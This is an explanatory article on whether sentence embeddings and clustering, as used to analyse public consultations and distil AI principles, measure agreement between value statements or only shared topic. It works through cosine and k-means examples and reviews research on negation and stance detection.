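# Do sentence embeddings measure agreement between value statements, or only shared topic?

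## What is measured when public statements are embedded and clustered?

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a neural network, that represents a text as a point in a space. Texts with similar content tend to lie close together, so software can sort thousands of them without anyone reading them all. Governments and researchers use embeddings to analyse public consultations, and some AI researchers use them to turn people's stated values into written principles for a language model. Typically, the software groups neighbouring points, a language model gives each group a title, and the titles appear in a report as themes, concerns or shared views.

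The main attraction of embedding and clustering public statements is speed. In 2025, Hiroshima Prefecture in Japan asked its residents what their digital future should look like and received 2,953 free-text answers, some 3,000 characters long. Officials ran the answers through Kouchou AI (広聴AI), an open-source tool, and had a grouped map of opinion in about 15 minutes. One official recalled that sorting such answers by hand and writing them up used to take several days.

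What such a map shows about people's values is less obvious. A value statement is a sentence in which someone says what ought to be done, protected or put first. Here are four invented ones about how an AI system should treat confidences:

1. "AI should keep what users tell it private."
2. "AI should not keep what users tell it private."
3. "My conversations must never be passed on."
4. "AI should alert someone when a user plans violence."

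Any reader can see that the first and third speakers are on the same side and that the second opposes them. A program given only the four points may or may not be able to detect this.

### From answers to themes

The first step is to divide the answers, because people rarely put one view in one answer. In the Grand Débat National, France's national consultation of 2019, contributors mixed facts, complaints and proposals on several policies in a single text. For *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) had annotators divide 1,231 contributions into 2,285 single-topic units, with as many as eleven from one contribution. Without this step, a text about both taxes and trains would get one embedding for two subjects. The team also had each unit reworded in a common style, partly because clear writing correlates with social and economic status. The reworded units produced better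 clusters than the originals.

In Hiroshima, a language model split the 2,953 answers into 3,179 separate opinions. This step can already change what people said. One resident wrote only "applying for bulky-rubbish collection", and the model, following instructions written by staff, expanded this into a wish for a simple digital application. It split another resident's sentence about roads, bridges, digital services and tourist facilities into two opinions under the tool's standard instructions and three under the staff's. One person can therefore account for several points on the map.

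Next an embedding model, the network that turns texts into sentence embeddings, converts each opinion into its list of numbers. The usual measure of how close two texts are is then cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For embeddings a and b with n coordinates each,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

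Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and none of them comes with a name. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that there were only two. Let the first follow how much a sentence uses the vocabulary of AI, users and privacy, and let the second be positive if the sentence favours secrecy and negative if it favours disclosure. Give statement 1 the embedding (24, 7), statement 2 (24, −7) and statement 3, which shares few words with the others, (3, 4). Their lengths are 25, 25 and 5, so

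cos(1, 2) = (24 × 24 − 7 × 7) / (25 × 25) = 527/625 ≈ 0.84

cos(1, 3) = (24 × 3 + 7 × 4) / (25 × 5) = 100/125 = 0.80.

Statement 2 is closer to statement 1 than statement 3 is, even though it takes the opposite side from statement 1. The numbers were chosen to give this result, and whether real models behave this way has to be tested. But the example shows how it could happen, because the formula adds up the contributions of all the coordinates, and a large overlap in vocabulary can outweigh a modest opposition.

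Many projects then reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions, often with UMAP, which is designed to roughly preserve which points are neighbours. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, reduces them to five dimensions. Kouchou AI reduces them to two, so that people can view the result as a map, and then forms its groups. Its groups therefore depend on distances in the two-dimensional map, which may not match the cosine similarities between the original embeddings.

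### How the groups form

Clustering automatically groups points that lie near one another. In k-means, the best-known method, the analyst chooses a number of clusters, K, and the program places K centres among the points. The program then assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until no point changes group.

Scaled to length 1, the three invented embeddings become (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28) and (0.6, 0.8). (For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 − 2 × cosine, so distance and cosine put neighbours in the same order.) If K = 2 and the centres start on statements 2 and 3, statement 1 joins statement 2, because its squared distance is 0.31 from statement 2 and 0.40 from statement 3. The centre of that pair moves to (0.96, 0), and nothing changes after that. This cluster contains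 a statement and its negation, so the coordinate for secrecy or disclosure averages to zero in its centre, leaving only the coordinate for the vocabulary of AI and privacy.

If the centres had started on statements 1 and 2, the procedure would have stopped with 1 and 3 together. Software usually runs the procedure from several starting points and keeps the tightest grouping, which here is the bad one.

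The choice of K also matters. In *Beyond Preferences*, which distils principles for AI from people's own words, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) point out that too large a K leaves duplicates and too small a K groups unrelated principles together. To remove duplicates, they prefer hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest texts step by step up to a chosen level of similarity. *The Infrastructure Divide* and *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (2024), which covers a survey of Los Angeles residents, use HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned. The Los Angeles team then trained a classifier to sort the unassigned answers into the existing topics, so an answer that had fitted no topic could still be counted under one.

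### Labels and reports

In Kouchou AI, a language model names each cluster by reading representative opinions from it and writing a title for what they have in common. Hiroshima's officials give the example of calls for more nurseries, shorter waiting lists and better after-school care, which would be titled "a better environment for raising children". The wording of the model's instructions has a large effect on the titles. With the standard instructions, 16 of the 20 top-level titles for the Hiroshima survey contained the word "digital", and with instructions that staff had written, 6 did.

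"AI and the privacy of conversations" would be an accurate title for the cluster that holds statements 1 and 2, but "People want AI to protect their privacy" would be false for half of it. A language model given both statements might well identify the disagreement in its output, but it can't if its sample contains only one side.

In Iwate Prefecture's *県民の多様な声の可視化をAIで支援する『ブロードリスニング』の検証結果について*, a report on a trial of the same tool, officials carefully describe the groups as opinions close in "meaning or topic". They also expect the tool to help them grasp what residents need, which is a bigger claim. Bell and colleagues openly use embeddings to estimate agreement. They score candidate principles drawn from general statements of values by how central they are in the embedding space, "as a soft proxy for consensus".

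There is good evidence that the pipeline can identify what people write about. Anthropic built a system of this kind, Clio, to see what people use its Claude models for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested it on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose subjects they knew in advance, and it put 94% of them in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. But the categories in that test were subjects, so a system could score 94% and still put supporters and opponents of a policy in the same cluster.

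*The Infrastructure Divide* uses clustering for the less demanding task of sorting the reasons behind each stance, rather than separating supporters from opponents. It first has a language model write an explanation of the stance in each post, then clusters those explanations.

### Three meanings of agreement

When a report says that statements or people "agree", it may mean one of three things:

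- The statements are logically compatible, so that both could be carried out in full.
- One person would endorse both statements.
- A group of people endorses the same statement.

Statements 1 and 4 show how the first meaning differs from the second. Read strictly, they are incompatible, because an AI system that learns of a planned attack from a user cannot both keep the secret and alert someone. But many people would sign both because they read statement 1 as a general rule with sensible exceptions. Conversely, proposals for a mosque and a casino are compatible, since a town could build both, but few residents may want both.

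The third meaning is about numbers of people. Suppose that 60 of 100 participants endorse statement 1 and 60 endorse statement 4. Each statement has a majority, but the number who endorse both could be anything from 20 to 60. Nobody can work out these figures from texts in which each person states only a view or two of their own and doesn't respond to anyone else's. That requires a vote matrix, a table that records whether each participant agrees, disagrees or passes on each statement. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces how deliberation platforms such as Polis and Remesh build these tables by having participants vote on one another's statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) formed its opinion groups from such votes, not from wording.

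A cluster of 300 similar texts fits none of the three meanings as it stands. It shows that the subject came up 300 times.

### Topic, stance and two kinds of similarity

A statement's topic is what it is about, and its stance is whether it supports or opposes a given proposal or claim. Statements 1 and 3 support the proposal that AI systems keep conversations private, and statement 2 opposes it. Statement 4 calls for disclosure in one kind of case but takes no position on the general proposal.

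Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, distinguish semantic similarity from preferential similarity. Two statements are semantically similar if they overlap in subject matter and meaning. They are preferentially similar if a person who holds one would endorse the other, which is the second of the three meanings above. The paper argues that standard embeddings capture semantic similarity, while methods for collective decisions require preferential similarity. Developers mostly train and score embedding models on semantic similarity. The usual training tasks, such as matching a query to a relevant document, reward a model for placing texts on the same subject close together, whether or not those texts are "mutually endorsable".

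Some theoretical work assumes the second kind. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) place opinions on a line, which they suggest could be derived from embeddings, and assume that each person approves of everything within one interval of it. In such a space, nearness would be a strong indicator of shared approval. They tested their method on simulated voters, so whether real embeddings yield such a line remained open.

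The four statements pair up as follows:

| Pair | Same topic? | Same stance on keeping conversations private? | Could one person endorse both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | No, opposite | No |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | No, opposite | Hardly |
| 1 and 4 | In part | Statement 4 takes none in general | Yes, but they conflict if a user reveals a plan for violence |
| 2 and 4 | In part | Statement 4 takes none in general | Yes |
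| 3 and 4 | In part | Statement 4 takes none in general | Yes, but they conflict if the speaker is the one planning violence |

The answer is "in part" because it depends on how broadly the topic is defined. All four statements fit under a broad heading such as "what AI may disclose", but under a narrower one statement 4 belongs with crime prevention. The pairs 1 and 4, and 3 and 4, can each produce a priority conflict, where someone endorses two values that cannot both be served, so one must come first. People who hold both statements in a pair have not yet said which one gives way, but this does not mean they are confused.

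### What a measure of agreement would have to do

To measure agreement, a similarity score would at least have to rank statement 3 above statement 2 as a neighbour of statement 1. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, by Blair and colleagues, compares an opinion that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics with two rewritten versions. One keeps nearly all the words but reverses the opinion, saying "illegal" and giving religion a place in politics. The other keeps the opinion but changes the words, calling for secular legislation. An off-the-shelf embedding model gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the faithful version 0.82. A program that merged everything above 0.8 would have put all three texts in one group.

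The score would also have to predict which statements real people endorse. Ranking statements 2 and 3 correctly does not guarantee this, since someone who wrote statement 1 might still reject statement 3 because of the word "never". Testing this requires votes or ratings as well as texts. The test compares something a participant wrote with one statement they approved of and one they rejected, and checks whether the approved statement is closer to what they wrote. A score with no information about agreement would be right half the time.

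## Why does a sentence land close to its own negation?

"AI should keep what users tell it private" and "AI should not keep what users tell it private" differ by one word, and most embedding models place them close together. This happens because shared topic matters much more than negation at all three stages of a model's development. Developers first train a network on ordinary text, then train it further on pairs of texts, and then compare versions by their benchmark scores. One common kind of training data does, however, push sentences away from their contradictions.

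### Opposite words turn up in the same contexts

The network underneath an embedding model usually learns language by predicting missing words. In "The council should ___ the new road", both "approve" and "reject" are good guesses. Because the two words appear in the same contexts in thousands of sentences, the network learns to represent them similarly. The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to a 1954 article by Zellig Harris, is the idea that a word's context reveals its meaning. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute the high cosine similarity of pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" to models' reliance on this hypothesis. They add that learning from context works very well in general but leaves models insensitive to negation and antonyms.

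"Not" is also only one word among many. A crude measure of similarity gives every word in the language its own coordinate, which is 1 if a sentence contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The first statement above has eight words, and its negation has the same eight plus "not", so their cosine similarity is 8 / (√8 × √9) ≈ 0.94. "My conversations must never be passed on" takes the same side as the first statement but scores 0 against it because they share no words.

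*SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) used this measure as the baseline in a competition for systems that judge how similar two sentences are. Although the measure treats "not" like any other word, its scores had an average correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, which would have ranked it 23rd among 44 entries.

Modern networks are much better than this because they adjust each word's representation to the rest of the sentence, so "not" can change how the network represents "keep". How much of that change reaches the final embedding depends on the next stage of training.

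### Training pulls together texts that answer the same query

Developers turn the network into an embedding model by contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the network until each text is closer to its partner than to other texts. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give the usual loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For pair i in a batch of N pairs it is

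ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ].

Here hᵢ is the embedding of the first text and hᵢ⁺ is the embedding of its partner. The sum runs over the partners of all N texts in the batch. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. The loss is close to zero when a text's own partner is clearly its nearest neighbour.

The other texts in a batch are typically chosen at random, so nearly all of them are about something else. Suppose N is 64, τ is 0.05, and a question about AI and privacy has a similarity of 0.8 to its own answer and 0.1 to each of the other 63 passages. The loss is then about 0.00005, which leaves training almost nothing to correct, and the model can reach that loss by recognising the topic alone. Adding a passage with the opposite answer and a similarity of 0.8 would raise the loss to about 0.69, but a random batch seldom contains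 one.

The training data may even pull opposing answers together. A passage in favour and a passage against both answer the question "Should AI keep conversations private?", and a good search engine returns both. If each passage has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the question, each lies within about 26 degrees of it. The passages are then at most 52 degrees apart, so their similarity to each other is at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62, whether or not they agree.

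Placing a sentence close to its negation is fine if the goal is search. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a benchmarking guide, explains that a model's training task determines which texts it will treat as similar. It gives the example of a model trained to match paraphrases, which may not match a question with its answer. By the same reasoning, a model trained to match questions with answers may not separate a yes from a no.

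Some training methods blur negation more directly. One method creates pairs without labelled data by deleting a random word from a sentence, then trains the model to place the two versions close together. When the deleted word is "not", the model learns to place a sentence near its negation. Gao and colleagues found that this worked worse than their own method, which feeds the identical sentence through the network twice with slightly different random noise. On a standard similarity benchmark, deleting one word scored 75.9 and their method scored 82.5.

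### The rating scale gives credit for a shared topic

That benchmark, the STS (semantic textual similarity) Benchmark, comes from the same series of competitions that Cer and colleagues describe. Human raters read two sentences and rate how similar they are from 0 to 5, and a model does well if its similarity scores rise and fall with the ratings. For most of the 2017 test data, five crowd workers rated each pair and the organisers averaged their ratings.

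A rating of 5 means that two sentences are equivalent, 4 that they differ in unimportant details, and 3 that they differ in important ones. A rating of 2 means that they are not equivalent but share some details, 1 that they only share a topic, and 0 that they are completely dissimilar. None of the six definitions mentions negation or contradiction. In the example pair for a rating of 2, one group flies "out of the nest" and the other "into the nest". The two sentences describe opposite movements but are rated higher than a pair that only shares a topic.

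The organisers, Cer and colleagues, knew about this problem. They distinguish similarity from mere relatedness, on which contradictory material can score highly, and give "night" and "day" as words that are closely related but not particularly similar. But a rater giving a single number must still decide how far a reversed meaning should lower the score, and the scale offers no guidance. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017), a work on multilingual language processing, states that a simple score leaves out important features such as negation, and treats the rating task as a complement to tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

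The 2017 test also took most of its sentences from image captions, which contain no arguments. Even a very close match to the ratings of such pairs would not show how a model handles support for and opposition to a policy.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how little the STS Benchmark depends on getting contradictions right. They used sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction, or neutral. A model trained to pull the entailment pairs together scored 84.9 on the benchmark. They then trained another model on 314,000 examples to pull the contradiction pairs together instead, and it scored 77.6. Although the score was lower, this model still ordered most of the benchmark's pairs correctly.

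### ArguAna rewards finding the opponent

Developers also compare embedding models on retrieval, where the model has to find the right document for a query. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) built *BEIR*, a widely used benchmark, from 18 retrieval datasets. In one of them, ArguAna, each query is an argument, on average 193 words long, and the right document is, unusually, the best argument against it.

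The task of finding an argument's best counterargument comes from Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein (2018), in *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge*. They hypothesized that the best counterargument takes up "the same aspects as the argument while having the opposite stance", so their method scored both similarity and dissimilarity. They tested the hypothesis on debates from idebate.org, and the published dataset, *ArguAna Counterargs* (2018), holds 6,753 pairs of an argument and its best counterargument. Among the opposing arguments in a debate, 7.6 on average, the method ranked the best counterargument first 60% of the time.

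In BEIR's ArguAna task, an embedding model ranks 8,674 documents for each of 1,406 queries using only a similarity score. Each query is an argument, and its one correct document is a counterargument. The model does well if that document ranks near the top, so a model that placed opposing arguments far apart would do badly.

ArguAna is only one of BEIR's 18 datasets, and BEIR provides no training examples for it, so any influence it has comes mainly through which models developers release and which ones users pick from a leaderboard. Finding counterarguments is also a reasonable task for a debating tool. But someone who chooses an embedding model for a public consultation by its average retrieval score is selecting, in small part, for the ability to place opposing statements close together.

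### Contradictions as negatives

There is a force in the other direction, and it comes from the labelled sentence pairs that Gao and colleagues used. The people who wrote those pairs started from a given sentence, the premise, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true if the premise was, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. So every premise comes with a contradiction on the same subject. Gao and colleagues added these contradictions to the loss as hard negatives, meaning texts that are easily mistaken for the right partner:

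ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ],

where hⱼ⁻ is the embedding of a contradiction. Now the topic is not enough, because the entailed sentence and the contradiction share it. The score on the STS Benchmark rose from 84.9 to 86.2, so in this case a bit more attention to contradiction also improved general similarity.

Training only has to make a contradiction less similar to the original sentence than an entailed sentence is. With τ at 0.05, a contradiction at a similarity of 0.5 adds only exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025 to the loss if the entailed sentence is at 0.8. Training therefore nearly stops correcting the model long before the original sentence and its contradiction point in opposite directions.

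Inference data is at most a small part of what large models are trained on. The popular embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 was fine-tuned on about a billion sentence pairs, some of them from inference datasets. Truong and colleagues measured the similarity it gives various sentences to "Global warming is real." The model placed "Global warming is a hoax" closer to that sentence (0.81) than "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

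### How often the negation comes out closer

A 2025 experiment tested ten embedding models on sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark. Eight were recent general-purpose models from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families, and two were older, including all-mpnet-base-v2. For each pair, the researchers added a negated version of the first sentence and checked whether the first sentence was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair.

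When people had rated the pair as very dissimilar, the negation was closer than the paired sentence in 99.27% of cases. This order is correct on the rating scale, since a sentence has more in common with its own negation than with an unrelated remark. A measure of agreement should reverse it, because someone who wants AI to keep conversations private can endorse an unrelated proposal about bulky rubbish but can't endorse the negation of their own view.

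Even when raters considered two sentences roughly or mostly equivalent (a rating between 0.6 and 0.8, rescaled to run from 0 to 1), the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases. For near-paraphrases, the eight recent models put the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77.25% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best of them, mxbai-embed-large-v1, did so in 83.64% of cases, and all-mpnet-base-v2 in 71.45%.

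All ten models did well on the benchmark's official task, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with human ratings. A model can score this high and still place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase about a quarter of the time.

NevIR, a 2023 test for search models, uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, one matching each document. A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and scores 0. A score below 25% therefore means that the model mostly doesn't respond to negation, not that it reverses its meaning.

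van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original tests and added newer models. Some of their results:

| Model | How it compares query and document | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | By shared words | 2.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | One embedding for each | 8.1% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | One embedding for each | 19.0% |
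| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | One embedding for each | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | One embedding for each | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Reads both together | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Reads both together | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Reads both together | 77.3% |

People score 100%. Size alone explains little of the pattern, since GritLM-7B has about as many parameters as gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and the successful Jina model has only 278 million. The models in the last three rows differ from the rest because they process the query and the document together. An embedding model has to compress the document before it has the query, so it may treat a negation as a minor detail even when the query depends entirely on it.

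These models date from 2025 or earlier, and embedding models have changed since. GritLM-7B did better than the others, which suggests that a single embedding can represent negation better than most do, though van den Elsen and colleagues could not say which feature of the model was responsible. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues also find that embedding-based search does worse on queries containing negation, and they built two more datasets for testing and training search models on such queries.

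*The Sound of Absence* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though it tested models that place sound recordings and written descriptions in one space. Its comparisons between texts are the part relevant to value statements. In both models tested, CLAP and WAVE-7B, a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. In WAVE-7B, switching between affirming and denying a sound changed the embedding only 12% as much as replacing the sound with a different one. Descriptions that mentioned the same sounds but negated different ones had a similarity of 0.90. These embeddings reflected which sounds a sentence mentioned much more strongly than which ones it denied.

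### What the embedding contains and what the cosine weighs

A negation can be present in an embedding and still have hardly any effect on cosine similarity, so the evidence does not show that embedding models discard negation.

Suppose that a sentence has the embedding c + d and its negation c − d, where c is what the two share, d is what separates them, and c and d are at right angles. Their cosine similarity is then

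(‖c‖² − ‖d‖²) / (‖c‖² + ‖d‖²) = 1 − 2p,

where p is the share of the squared length that belongs to d. For the invented embeddings (24, 7) and (24, −7), one for keeping conversations private and one against, p is 49/625, or about 0.08, and the similarity is 0.84. Yet a program that looked only at the sign of the second coordinate would tell the two apart every time. It could still do so if p were 0.001 and the similarity 0.998. Real embeddings are noisier, and nobody knows in advance which combination of coordinates to look at, but the principle holds.

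The researchers who ran the experiment with STS pairs put this to use. They left the models as they were and gave some coordinates more weight than others. From training examples, they estimated how much each coordinate contributed to telling a sentence's paraphrase from its negation, and they assigned larger weights to the coordinates that helped. A single setting, chosen by trial on the training data, controlled how strongly the weights favoured those coordinates. Multiplying both embeddings by the weights w before comparing them amounts to using a weighted cosine:

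cos_w(a, b) = Σ wᵢ²aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σ wᵢ²aᵢ²) × √(Σ wᵢ²bᵢ²) ).

In the invented example, doubling the second coordinate changes the statement for privacy to (24, 14), its negation to (24, −14), and the plea never to pass conversations on from (3, 4) to (3, 8). The similarity between the first statement and its negation falls from 0.84 to 0.49, while its similarity to the plea falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, so the statement is now closer to the plea, which agrees with it, than to its negation.

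After re-weighting, the eight recent models ranked the paraphrase above the negation in 81.93% of cases, up from 77.25%. The gain was largest for bge-large-en-v1.5, which went from 79.82% to 86.73%. The average correlation with human similarity ratings dropped by only about one point out of 100.

The results were clearer on SemAntoNeg, a harder benchmark that combines negations with antonyms. A model must pick the right paraphrase out of three, which requires recognising, for example, that "not open" can mean the same as "closed". The two older models scored about 33%, no better than guessing, and the eight recent ones averaged 59%. With weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples, the recent models rose to 74%, and with 1,000 examples to 75%. Three larger embedding models built on language models went from 65% to 77%.

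The weights are the same for every text, so they cannot add information about a particular sentence. The improvement must come from information that was already in the embedding but had too little influence on the ordinary cosine. For the same reason, researchers can hope to recover other things from an existing embedding, such as what a person would vote for, without retraining the model.

But the coordinates that help with one kind of negation evidently help less with another. Applying the weights from the simple STS negations to SemAntoNeg improved the recent models' scores by only 2.4 points on average.

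Researchers have examined the same distinction more closely in image search. CLIP, a well-known model, gives an image and a caption one embedding each and ranks images by their similarity to the caption. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared its rankings for "a X" and "no X" across many kinds of object. The two rankings should have been roughly opposite, but they were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. CLIP could recognize the objects, since it scored images with the object above images without it 88% of the time when asked for the object.

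Negation still shifted the text embedding in a similar direction for different objects. When Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X", the differences had an average cosine of 0.62 across objects. To measure the negation's influence, they split each query's embedding into a part explained by the embeddings of the objects alone and a remainder. The object part dominated the ranking. For "no X", the ordinary score put an image without the object above an image with it only 12% of the time. Amplifying the remainder raised that figure towards 66%.

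Amplifying the remainder did not always help. For queries of the form "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way and raised the scores of images with both objects. An embedding can respond consistently to a negation without representing what the negation means.

Researchers disagree about how well a single embedding can be corrected to handle negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a negation direction in CLIP's embedding space and steers queries along it without retraining. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that this kind of correction only weakens the unwanted object's influence, because it changes the text embedding without checking it against the image, and that a single embedding cannot express matching and exclusion at once.

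The objection in *Know-Thy-Not* is stronger for images than for value statements. A photograph contains no "not", so its embedding has nothing for the word to match or oppose. Two sentences can each express support or opposition, as in the invented example. The image results therefore show that a model can encode negation without its similarity scores reflecting it, but they are weak evidence of how well a text model could do. The re-weighting results are better evidence of that.

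### Training on negations has a price

The other option is to change the embeddings. Truong and colleagues did this for all-mpnet-base-v2 with examples written by GPT-3.5. They had the language model negate each of about 50,000 sentences in four ways: with "not" on the verb, with words such as "no" or "never", with prefixes such as "un-", and with an antonym. It also wrote two hedged versions of each, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". The team discarded rewritings that strayed too far from the original wording, which left 31,000 sentences. Each of the resulting 248,000 training examples consisted of a sentence, a hedged version to pull closer to it and a negation to push away from it.

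Afterwards, the similarity of "Global warming is real" to "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Its similarity to a more cautious statement, that there isn't enough evidence to claim that global warming is real, was 0.58. The score on NevIR rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, and the average over four negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54.

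It is less certain that a model trained this way has learned negation in general. van den Elsen and colleagues trained several models on NevIR and then tested them on ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that exclude something, such as one asking which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. The ordinary embedding model reached about 50% on NevIR but did not improve on ExcluIR, and training on ExcluIR did not help it with NevIR. Training on one benchmark improved results on the other only for a model that reads the query and the document together. The embedding model had probably learned patterns specific to its training dataset, so training on one kind of opposition may not help with another. Truong and colleagues got a small gain on ExcluIR without training on it, from 69% to 73%, which they attribute more to the variety of their negations than to the number of examples.

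Models that improved on negation got worse at other tasks. The embedding model that van den Elsen and colleagues trained on NevIR became much worse at ordinary search, and sometimes ranked documents about other well-known people above documents containing the name in the query. Stopping the training at a better point recovered part of the loss and lowered the NevIR score by only about one point. Truong and colleagues report a modest drop in the average over 56 general benchmark datasets, from 58.8 to 57.1, but retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8 and clustering from 43.7 to 36.9.

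The drop in clustering performance would matter in a consultation, where clustering is the main use of the embeddings. Part of the drop may result from the new behaviour itself, since the usual clustering benchmarks check whether texts on the same subject end up together, and a model that moves opposing texts apart will sometimes split a subject in two. The original embeddings are better for finding out what residents wrote about. Officials who also want to know who is on which side could keep a second, re-weighted copy for that comparison.

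## Can an embedding model tell support from opposition?

People often oppose a proposal without negating anything. Someone who writes "The police need to see what criminals tell chatbots" is against statement 1, "AI should keep what users tell it private", but their sentence contains no "not" and shares few words with the statement. A model that handled every negation correctly could still miss this opposition. Recognising stance is therefore a separate ability from handling negation, and it has its own tests.

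A statement can support or oppose something without naming it. In *Detecting Stance in Tweets And Analyzing its Interaction with Sentiment*, Sobhani, Mohammad and Kiritchenko give the example "The pregnant are more than walking incubators, and have rights!" Readers can tell that its writer probably favours legal abortion. In their 2016 dataset, 67% of the tweets about abortion contained none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and 28% of the tweets about Hillary Clinton did not name her.

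### What stance benchmarks ask

Those tweets come from SemEval-2016 Task 6, a competition that set the usual format for stance detection. A system receives a tweet and a target, such as "Legalization of Abortion" or "Atheism", and must decide whether the writer is in favour of the target, against it, or neither. At least eight crowd workers labelled each of the 4,163 tweets, which covered five targets. People find the task hard too. Annotators' agreement on stance was 73%, and it rose to 82% after the organisers dropped the tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed.

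The score combines precision P (the share of tweets labelled "against" that really are against) and recall R (the share of tweets really against that the system labels so). For each side,

F = 2PR / (P + R),

and the final score is the average of F for "favour" and F for "against". The averaging prevents a system from doing well by always choosing the commoner side. Of the abortion tweets in the test set, 67.5% were against. A system that labelled all of them "against" would have an F of 0.81 for that side and 0 for the other, so its score would be 0.40.

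The best of the 19 competing teams scored 0.678. Sobhani and colleagues later reached 0.703 with a simpler system, which learned a separate classifier for each of the five targets. A single classifier for all five did worse. When a tweet expressed an opinion about someone or something other than the target, their system did little better than always guessing the most common label.

VAST, a later benchmark with many more topics, tests whether a system can tell if a passage is for a given topic, against it or neutral. Its test set includes 600 topics that do not occur in the training data, so a system can't succeed by memorising the typical vocabulary of each side. *TATA* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) reported an F score of 0.771 on these new topics, up from 0.723 for the best earlier system.

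Other benchmarks compare two texts directly. In same-side classification, a model predicts whether two arguments on a topic take the same side, without having to identify that side. In *Detecting Dissonant Stance in Social Media*, Varadarajan, Soni and colleagues (2022) had models classify pairs of claims as consonant, dissonant or neither, without giving them the topic of the dispute. The claims came from Kialo, a debating website where users attach arguments for and against a claim, and then for and against each of those arguments. One dissonant pair sets "Zoos cause suffering and harm to animals" against a claim that we can't know whether animals feel pain as humans do.

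This task is the closest to what a consultation needs. On topics absent from its training data, the best model had an average F of 0.717 over the three labels, compared with 0.339 for random guessing. It also beat a model trained only on the topic being tested (0.653), which suggests that some signs of disagreement carry over from one subject to another. But it scored only 0.420 on 57 pairs of short phrases from tweets. The "neither" label is also somewhat doubtful, since the researchers made those pairs by randomly matching claims from the same debate, which could easily be on opposite sides.

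These scores date from 2016 to 2023, so they don't show what the language models of 2026 can do. They may not have been a good measure of understanding at the time, either. Garg and Caragea (2024) point out in *Stanceformer* that earlier classifiers performed about equally well whether or not they used the target. A classifier that does well without the target must rely heavily on other clues in the text, such as an angry tone.

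### Why labels and a target help

The classifiers above had two things that clustering lacks. One is labels. Recall the invented embeddings, in which one coordinate followed the vocabulary of privacy and another followed stance, and add a third coordinate for the vocabulary of rubbish collection. Suppose there are four statements, for and against private conversations and for and against free rubbish collection:

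- for privacy: (24, 7, 0)
- against privacy: (24, −7, 0)
- for free collection: (0, 7, 24)
- against free collection: (0, −7, 24)

The squared distance between the two statements on privacy is 14² = 196, while that between the two supporting statements is 24² + 24² = 1,152. If k-means has to form two groups, the tightest grouping puts the privacy statements in one and the rubbish statements in the other, so each group contains one supporting and one opposing statement. A classifier trained on labelled examples would learn to use only the sign of the second coordinate, and it would classify all four statements correctly.

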